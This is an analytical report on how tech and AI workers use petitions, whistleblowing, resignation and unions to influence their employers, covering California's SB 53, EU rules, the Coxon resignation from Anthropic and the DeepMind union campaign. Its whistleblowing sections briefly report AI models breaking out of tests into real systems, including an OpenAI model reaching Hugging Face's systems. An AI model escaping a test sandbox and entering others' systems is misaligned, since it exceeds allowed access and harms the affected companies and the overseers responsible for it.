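In August 2018 the press revealed Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Employees signed letters demanding more openness and then cancellation, and Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values". In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Abdalla counts this as a success for workers, but politicians, including Vice President Mike Pence, had also attacked Dragonfly, and Google's privacy staff had objected to how the team obtained its search data. Google would also have needed the Chinese government's permission to launch.

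The Google walkout that November was far larger than most tech protests. *Move Fast and Build Solidarity*, in The Nation, describes demands ranging from better procedures for sexual harassment complaints to a workers' representative on the board, and Logic, a technology magazine, notes that they also covered contractors. Google ended forced arbitration for its employees and published an internal report on harassment cases, but it did not give workers a board seat. Staff pressure very probably helped, since Google made its first concession within a week. But Microsoft and Uber had already stopped requiring arbitration for harassment claims, so Google was also catching up with other companies. One organiser interviewed by Sum and colleagues thought the walkout's main achievement was inspiring workers elsewhere to unionise.

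In June 2018, about 500 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police and to stop supplying computing services to Palantir. The letter alone was not enough, and Amazon kept selling facial recognition to the police for two more years. In June 2020, after the police murder of George Floyd brought millions of people out to protest, IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business, and Amazon suspended police use of its software almost immediately. Amazon made the suspension indefinite in 2021, but it did not cover the demand about Palantir. Researchers had shown in 2018 that such systems were less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and civil rights groups had campaigned against Amazon since May of that year. Boag and colleagues argue that this work gave companies a ready-made response when the protests came.

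In April 2024 Google employees staged sit-ins at offices in New York and California to demand that the company cancel Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, saying that they had disrupted the workplace. The contract reportedly barred Google from withdrawing in response to boycott pressure, so a polite petition might also have failed.

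Microsoft employees won a partial concession in a similar dispute in 2025. They campaigned for the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft fired some of the activists who interrupted executives' speeches that spring. In early August the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Later that month activists occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several more employees. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but kept other contracts with the Israeli military.

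Smith credited the Guardian's reporting and said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The outcome fits Abdalla's theory of the radical flank, since management refused the radical demand and granted a smaller one. But it would look much the same if managers had reacted only to the news. At the least, Microsoft had its own rule that the unit appeared to be breaking, and reporters supplied the evidence.

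### Who has lost power since 2022

In February 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* described a movement with "unprecedented momentum". By the end of that year, interest rates had risen sharply and large technology companies had begun laying people off.

JS Tan, an organiser and one of the researchers behind *Unlikely Organizers*, told Jacobin that the layoffs were partly political. In Tan's account, employers blamed progressive politics for staff unrest and targeted diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators to regain control. Companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic also had financial reasons to cut jobs, so it is hard to know how much politics mattered. Whatever the motive, closing an ethics team removes some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

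*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reported that close to 400,000 tech workers had lost their jobs since the start of 2025. Some of the organisers that Sum and colleagues interviewed, including engineers, had been out of work for well over a year. A threat to quit means much less when the worker might spend a year looking for another job. Workers on H-1B visas have even more to lose, because their right to stay in the United States is tied to an employer.

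AI-written code probably weakens ordinary engineers' bargaining power further. If AI can do much of a programmer's work, the company loses less when that programmer leaves, and it can keep more of its work going during a strike. AI may have this effect even if it isn't very good. Mazo told Bansal that AI companies' promises of automation had created a "permission structure" for layoffs, which makes workers feel replaceable whether or not they are.

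People who have already lost their jobs have almost no bargaining power. In April 2026, more than 600 laid-off Oracle employees signed a letter asking for better severance pay. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, so the employees sent those too, but nothing changed. They could no longer threaten to leave, and without much public attention they could do little damage to Oracle's reputation.

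Current employees did somewhat better at Meta, which wanted to record their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. More than 1,600 people signed a petition against the programme, and in June Meta said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Meta later suspended the programme over inadequate privacy protection, according to CBINEWS's *AI替代引发加剧劳资矛盾* (2026), a Chinese trade press article. It isn't clear how much the petition influenced that decision.

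Layoffs have not stopped people from organising. Clarissa Redwine, an organiser who spoke to Jacobin alongside Tan, thought activity had reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025 and had since revived, mostly over AI. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. Hirschman's theory would predict that people who can't easily leave complain more but have less effect.

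The leading researchers have much more bargaining power. Competitors were still recruiting them aggressively in 2026, even as other tech workers struggled to find jobs, so these researchers could leave easily and their employers would notice. But few have publicly threatened to leave over a contract. Many own shares that could make them rich if they stay, and some help run the projects that their colleagues want to stop. Their power may not last, because companies are also using AI to automate research.

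## Whistleblowing and public resignation

One junior employee can blow the whistle by telling an outsider what the company is doing, and a single document may be enough to prove it. A petition, by contrast, needs hundreds of names, and a threat to quit works only if the company would struggle to replace the person making it. A public resignation can also inform outsiders if the person leaving explains what is wrong. Whistleblowing and public resignation both depend on outsiders acting on the information, and outsiders differ greatly in what they can do.

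### Who can receive a disclosure

Employees may hand over documents, describe what they saw, or quit and publish their reasons. Documents are the most useful to an investigator because the company can't easily dispute them. Sharing them is also the riskiest option, since copying them may break a confidentiality agreement.

The possible recipients have very different powers:

- A regulator or a state attorney general can demand records and take the company to court, but generally only over conduct that may break a rule.
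- A legislature can summon executives, subpoena documents and change the law. Changing the law takes a majority, and often years.
- A court can order a company to hand over evidence or stop what it is doing, once somebody with a legal claim has sued.
- A reporter can check the story, keep the source's name secret and publish within days, but cannot force the company to answer.
- Members of the public can stop buying the product, or vote for politicians who promise to regulate it.

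In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Congress. The Journal reported Facebook's own finding that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and within weeks the publicity led the company to pause its plans for a children's version of the app. Congress, which could have set a rule for every company, held hearings but had not passed one three years later. The Senate passed a child safety bill in 2024, but the House did not.

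### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best evidence on how much whistleblowers find comes from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets of more than $750 million.

Employees exposed 17% of the fraud cases, more than the press (13%) or regulators of particular industries (13%). Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, found 10% and 7%. Employees saw the fraud up close but had little reason to report it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

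Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the US government and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. The law matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds studied in that industry and 14% of those elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study covers only frauds that were discovered, so it cannot show what share of all fraud employees report.

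Employees at AI companies also see the work up close. If anything, this matters more in AI, because no outside auditor has spent decades learning how to examine a frontier model. Other parts of the finding apply less well. Fraud is illegal, so some official had the power to punish it once an employee exposed it, but a company that releases a dangerous model may be breaking no law. Rewards are limited in the same way, because they are a share of what the government collects, and it collects nothing from a company that has broken no rule.

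Securities law offers a partial way around this. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and that OpenAI was preparing its own. Both companies will have to disclose their risks to investors, so an employee who knows that a prospectus hides a serious danger would have information the SEC could act on. But the SEC's role is to protect investors, so a company could satisfy it by describing the danger accurately, and still build the model.

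### OpenAI's exit agreements

No one can act on what employees know unless the employees are free to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay.

The agreement made it harder for employees to speak out when they resigned, because doing so risked money they could keep by leaving quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

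After the Vox story, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

OpenAI's concession was a quick success for disclosure. It was also easy for the company to make, because the contract clause it gave up was hard to defend in public, and dropping it did not require delaying a model or losing a customer. The clause had probably kept people quiet until then, though nobody outside the company could know how many. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

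### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles, some of which have fared better than others.

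| Request | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | Partly met. OpenAI had dropped its clause two weeks earlier. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing similar clauses from its standard severance agreements. California now bars contracts that block certain safety disclosures. |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly met. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. New York's attorney general and the European Commission's AI Office accept anonymous reports. No independent expert organisation has a comparable role across the industry. |
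| A culture in which staff can criticise openly, provided they protect trade secrets | Hard to verify, and it probably varies by company. |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Largely unmet in the United States. European law protects some public disclosures. |

Companies have stronger reasons to resist the last request than the others. An employee who publishes test results could reveal trade secrets, or show criminals how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. But without this protection, an employee who has tried every official channel and still thinks a disaster is coming must either stay quiet or speak publicly and face the consequences.

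Even a company that promises not to retaliate can fire a critic and give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that this was retaliation. Outsiders cannot rule out OpenAI's account either, so other employees deciding whether to speak up have to guess what happened.

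### What the law protects in late 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they are government employees. Most state laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. New York's also covers reports to a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

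California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules apply more directly to AI companies, and Congress has been considering a federal law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees, and contractors in the 2026 version |
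| Which disclosures | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | The company, federal officials or Congress |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and other relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

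SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects all employees who report a violation of the law. For reports of a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, it protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds the definition of "covered employees" ambiguous, so some people cannot be sure whether they qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

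The potential harm must also be very large. The definition reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

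In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded the whistleblower support group AIWI, think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned a government body. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe or to believe that OpenAI had violated the Act, and a break-in at one company might not qualify.

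SB 53 makes it easier for employees to learn their rights. Companies must give staff written notice every year and have them acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The law also requires quarterly reports on internal disclosures, but these do not have to go to an officer or director whom an employee has accused, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains.

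The European rules protect more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A company that punishes someone who made a protected report has to prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Employees who go public also keep their protection if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. This protection for going public comes close to the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter.

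Whistleblowers in the EU still have to report a breach of the law to be protected. The AI Act makes this easier because it imposes a broad duty to reduce systemic risks, so an employee who thinks the company has ignored such a risk can report it as a breach. It is much less clear whether an engineer in San Francisco could rely on these protections, which work through the national laws of EU countries.

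In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

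Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far, partly because it would stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration. Courts have also applied its "substantial and specific" standard to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. But like SB 53, it is mainly meant for people who report to their employer or the government, and would do little for someone who goes to a newspaper.

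### The same test results, sent to two people

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works at a large AI company, testing its models for hacking ability. She finds that an unreleased model can break into a payment network and shut it down with no human help. She estimates that one attack could destroy $3 billion of property. Her managers have read her report and still plan to release the model next month.

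She sends the results to California's attorney general. SB 53 very probably protects her, because assessing this kind of risk is her job, the danger passes the $1 billion threshold, and the law covers reports to the attorney general. She only needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she stays protected even if her estimate turns out to be wrong. If the company fires her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

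If she sends the same results to a newspaper instead, SB 53 does not protect the disclosure. The company could fire her and might sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

Going to the newspaper might do more to delay the release than telling the attorney general, even though the law gives the engineer the most protection for telling the attorney general and the least for going to the press. The attorney general can find out whether the company followed its published safety framework and filed the required reports, and can seek a penalty if it did not, but SB 53 does not let the attorney general forbid the release because the model is dangerous. A front-page story might embarrass the company into a delay, or frighten its customers or investors into demanding one.

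### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses the best human experts, and a self-improving system would help design its own successors.

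Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because no competitor would be as careful. He also wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

*Gambling with our lives*, an Associated Press story (Huamani, 2026), reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* soon put the main post at over 115 million views, which would include repeat views.

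Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. This made his warning more credible, since sceptics often dismiss talk of extinction as a way for AI companies to make their products seem powerful. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but publicly accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise its value.

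Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence behave as intended. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That current employees said this under their own names is some evidence of the open culture that the Right to Warn letter asked for.

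Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The next day, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a post urging Congress to pass AI safety rules, though he cited OpenAI's own models and research as the reason.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners". He did not reveal a hidden test result or accuse the company of breaking a rule. His most newsworthy disclosure was what his colleagues believed. That is useful for the public to know, but an investigator would not have known from it which records to request.

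### Whether anything changed

Similar warnings had attracted much less attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises". He did not name a particular decision he objected to, and NE Herald's *World in peril* (2026) reported that commentators could only guess that compromises on safety had driven him out. Coxon was blunter, and his timing was better because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems.

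Coxon's resignation does not appear to have changed any company decision. Both companies had already paused some work to investigate the break-outs, and Nolan attributes those pauses partly to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to slow the automation of AI development. If Nolan is right, the letter had more effect than the resignation, perhaps because the companies still needed the people who signed it. But the pauses were limited. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The training had started on 28 August, several weeks after the letter.

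Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced one to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Others proposed a special committee on AI. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed little urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

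The most serious effort was a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse wrote in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. That claim seems too strong, because the story LaCasse was summarising, Gold's (2026) *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described the bill as already in the works and reported that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Cruz also said the bill was about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, whereas Coxon was mainly worried about AI that escapes human control.

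Less than three weeks later, the negotiations had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that no committee would take up the bill before the election. Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

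State and local officials did more, though little of it clearly followed from the resignation. California's governor signed two bills on AI audits and independent safety assessments the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had already passed them. On 17 September, news came that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, was urging AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal. The alert named no company, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James may have been responding to the publicity or preparing to enforce the state's RAISE Act in January.

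The link between dissent and regulation is clearest in New York City. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify alongside representatives of the companies on 5 October about a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Unlike a post on X, a hearing lets lawmakers question a critic and a company in the same room. But the council still has to pass the bills, and a city has limited power over a company that trains its models elsewhere.

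So Coxon's resignation mostly changed what people paid attention to. This could still matter, because laws take longer than three months to pass and the new Congress may be more willing to act. Even if it does, his influence would be hard to separate from that of the summer's cyberattacks, which had given lawmakers a reason to worry before he spoke.

A more specific disclosure can give lawmakers something to investigate, as Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows. That week Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and asked for answers by 1 October. He could ask them because the attack was a particular event, with a date, a victim and a company that had run the test. An employee who knew that OpenAI's answers were false could tell his subcommittee which ones and why. Coxon's warning about a race was much broader, which makes it harder to turn into detailed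 questions.

Coxon seems to have understood that one departure would not be enough. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Marks explained why they might hesitate: companies keep building, he wrote, because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Companies can use that excuse until a rule binds all of them.

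From 1 January 2027, an engineer who learns that a large developer has hidden a safety incident will be able to report it through the New York attorney general's portal, and the attorney general will be able to sue the developer under the RAISE Act. An engineer can use the same portal if her company publishes its safety framework and reports every incident on time but releases a model she believes is dangerous. However, the Act doesn't give the attorney general power to stop the release, even if the office believes her report.

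## Unions and collective bargaining

A union lets employees act together through an organisation that the employer may have a legal duty to deal with, whereas an engineer who resigns over a reckless release or reports it to the attorney general acts alone. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are now trying to win recognition for two unions, mainly because they object to Google's military contracts.

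### What a union adds to a petition

Sundar Pichai had no duty to answer the Maven letter in 2018 or the letter against the classified contract in 2026. Union recognition would change that. An employer that recognises a union, voluntarily or because the law requires it, accepts that the union bargains for a defined group of staff and must negotiate with it on certain subjects. In Britain, the employer must also share information the union needs for bargaining, and if it doesn't, the union may ask a public tribunal to order disclosure, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The employer must also consult the union about collective redundancies and, if the union asks, about health and safety.

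Health and safety in this sense means the safety of people at work. Unions have done a lot to make coal mines safer for miners, but a dangerous AI model mostly threatens people who don't work at the company that built it.

A union can also outlast its organisers, because it has dues, records and paid officials whom the employer doesn't employ and so can't fire. Alex Turner, by contrast, ran much of his campaign against Google's Pentagon contract himself and then quit.

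British law also gives members some protection by treating it as unfair to dismiss someone for joining a lawful strike. This protection used to end after 12 weeks, but it now lasts as long as the strike, according to the government guide *Trade union requirements*. It does not cover sit-ins like the ones for which Google fired employees in 2024.

Finally, a union can get an employer's promises written into a contract. Google dropped its weapons pledge unilaterally in 2025, which it could not have done if the pledge had been a contract term. American unions can enforce their agreements in court, and most agreements also send disputes to an independent arbitrator. In Britain, the agreement between union and employer is usually not binding in itself, but its terms about pay or duties become part of each worker's employment contract, which is binding. A researcher's right to turn down certain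 projects could become binding in this way, but a promise about which governments Google sells to probably could not, because it isn't a term of anyone's employment.

### How a British union wins recognition

A union can ask for recognition at any time, and an employer can simply agree. If it refuses, the union can turn to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide for applications received since 30 October 2026, sets out a procedure with tight deadlines:

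1. The union writes to the employer and identifies the group of workers it wants to represent, known as the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to respond.
2. If the employer refuses but is willing to talk, the two sides get another 20 working days, or longer if they both agree. They can bring in Acas, the public conciliation service.
3. If the talks fail, the union applies to the CAC. A panel of three checks, among other things, that the employer has at least 21 workers and that at least 10% of the bargaining unit belong to the union. It has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application, though it can extend this.
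4. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel normally decides within another 10, and it must put effective management ahead of every other consideration.
5. The panel can recognise the union without a ballot if more than half of the unit are members. If it holds a ballot, the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
6. The union and the employer agree on how they will bargain, or the CAC imposes a procedure that the courts can enforce.

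Parliament recently made it much easier for a union to win recognition. Until April 2026, a union had to show that most of the bargaining unit would probably support recognition, and then win votes from at least 40% of the unit. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a Central Arbitration Committee notice, announced the end of both requirements. If only 300 people vote in a unit of 1,000, a union can now win with 151 votes, whereas it previously needed at least 400.

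Applying still carries risks. Once the CAC accepts an application, the same union can't apply again for much the same group for three years, even if it withdraws the application. If two rival unions apply for overlapping groups and each has 10% membership, the CAC must reject both applications. It must also normally reject an application if the employer already has a recognition agreement covering even one worker in the group.

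These rules could matter at Google, where another union, Prospect, is recruiting. On 30 October unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces, and employers that keep refusing them access can be fined up to £500,000. Three days later Google and Prospect announced that the union could meet staff in Google's British offices, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Prospect hopes to win recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work. Its plans don't appear to include military contracts.

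After the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) accepts an application, it can act against an employer that threatens or bribes workers to influence the result. An employer that ignores the CAC's orders risks having the union recognised without a vote. Many cases end before that stage. The CAC counted 19 voluntary agreements in 2025–26 and did not have to impose a bargaining procedure.

Recognition through the CAC requires an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays only, though the two sides can agree to add other subjects. The employer has to negotiate but does not have to agree, so a union with a weak position may get little more than meetings.

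### The DeepMind campaign

Google DeepMind's London staff began organising in February 2025, after Google removed its weapons pledge, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Google's classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026 gave them another reason to organise. In early May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google in a letter to recognise them as joint representatives of at least 1,000 staff.

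*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of voters backed the bid to unionise in a ballot of CWU members at DeepMind. Other staff had no vote, so several headlines were misleading when they announced that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. Union members usually want their employer to recognise their union, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising. The union's announcement did not include the number of voters, and without it the percentage shows little about support across the office. If 150 members had voted, for example, 98% would be 147 people, or about one in seven of the 1,000 staff.

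On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered to continue discussions through Acas, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A Google spokesperson called the Acas meeting "a standard next step" in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Accepting the offer was sensible for the unions, because a union that rejects an employer's timely offer of Acas talks can lose its right to go to the CAC.

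The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that managers had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't. He added that Google respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union.

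On 12 November the two unions applied to the CAC. According to Bot Mutiny, the application covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. The organisers emailed all of DeepMind's British staff the same day, asking them to vote and saying "we want a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example.

The unions still had no ballot date at the start of December. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that a vote covering 1,200 people was coming soon. Organisers told her they hoped more than half the office would take part. The vote could easily be in 2027. The CAC's 10 working days to accept the application ran out on 26 November unless it extended them, and a dispute over the bargaining unit could take another 30 working days.

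The CWU branch that represents the DeepMind staff has had such a dispute at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, where it also represents British staff. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes how the two sides failed to agree on whether the unit should include managers, so the CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October. DeepMind could have the same dispute, since some of its researchers also lead teams.

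When Sofia Liguori, who had been part of the union campaign, resigned from DeepMind in October, she published an employment contract that barred researchers from ever sharing negative opinions of the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend those clauses in existing contracts, and that organisers think the bad publicity has made managers more cautious with them. Steinhorn spoke mainly to union supporters, who have an interest in sounding confident. If they are right, Liguori's disclosure has pushed DeepMind to reconsider its contracts before the union has any legal rights.

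### Which demands the union could force

The organisers have asked Google for four things unrelated to pay, hours or holidays. They want it to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, Google now argues that staff can bargain over those three subjects but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Newswav's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* likewise reports that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. This is an accurate description of Google's legal duty, so the company could refuse to discuss its work with the Pentagon even if every employee voted for the union.

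The union could still ask, and it could offer concessions, such as accepting a smaller pay rise in exchange for an ethics body. If that failed, it could strike, but British law only protects strikes over employment matters such as terms, duties and discipline. A strike over Google's choice of customers might not be protected.

In a similar British case, *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a protected dispute, because the union was objecting to where the BBC sent its programmes. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the dispute might have been protected if the union had asked for a new condition of employment that staff need not work on broadcasts to South Africa. A judge in a later case was sceptical, warning that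 a union can't turn a political cause into an employment dispute just by proposing a contract term about it.

The right to refuse projects looks a lot like Denning's suggestion, so it is the demand the union is most likely to force. It would protect a researcher who didn't want to work on software for choosing targets, but it might do little to stop the software, because Google could give the work to somebody else. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, and the British bargaining unit would not include them.

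It is also unclear what counts as a project when so many customers use the same model. An employee can decline to join the team working on a drone contract. But the Pentagon uses Gemini, so a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for the Pentagon too. A researcher who wanted no part in military work might have to refuse most of the job.

An independent ethics body could do more than excuse people from working on a sale, because it might stop the sale altogether. The restored pledge would also apply to the whole company. But Google has the least legal reason to discuss these demands, and meeting them would cost it the most.

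Computer Weekly reports that DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work that they expect to significantly improve products such as Gemini. This would hurt Google more than a lunchtime protest, but not immediately, because existing models don't get worse when researchers stop work on the next one. Liguori is more optimistic and told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance. Like any other strike, a research strike would need a proper ballot and notice to be legally protected.

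### What American law allows

Most frontier AI staff work in the United States, where a union generally must win a majority in an election at one employer, as Sum and colleagues explain. The company must then bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", a phrase from the National Labor Relations Act that covers more than the British list. In *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court decided that the phrase covered even the price of food in a factory cafeteria.

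An employer's duty to bargain does not cover its choice of customers. First National Maintenance, a cleaning company, dropped a nursing home as a client after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the people who cleaned there. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over the decision, although it did have to bargain over the effects on staff. If an employer doesn't have to bargain over dropping a customer even when people lose their jobs as a result, it almost certainly doesn't have to bargain over accepting the Pentagon as one. A union at Google could insist on discussing what happens to engineers who don't want a security clearance. It could also raise the Pentagon contract itself, but it couldn't lawfully hold up the whole labor agreement over it.

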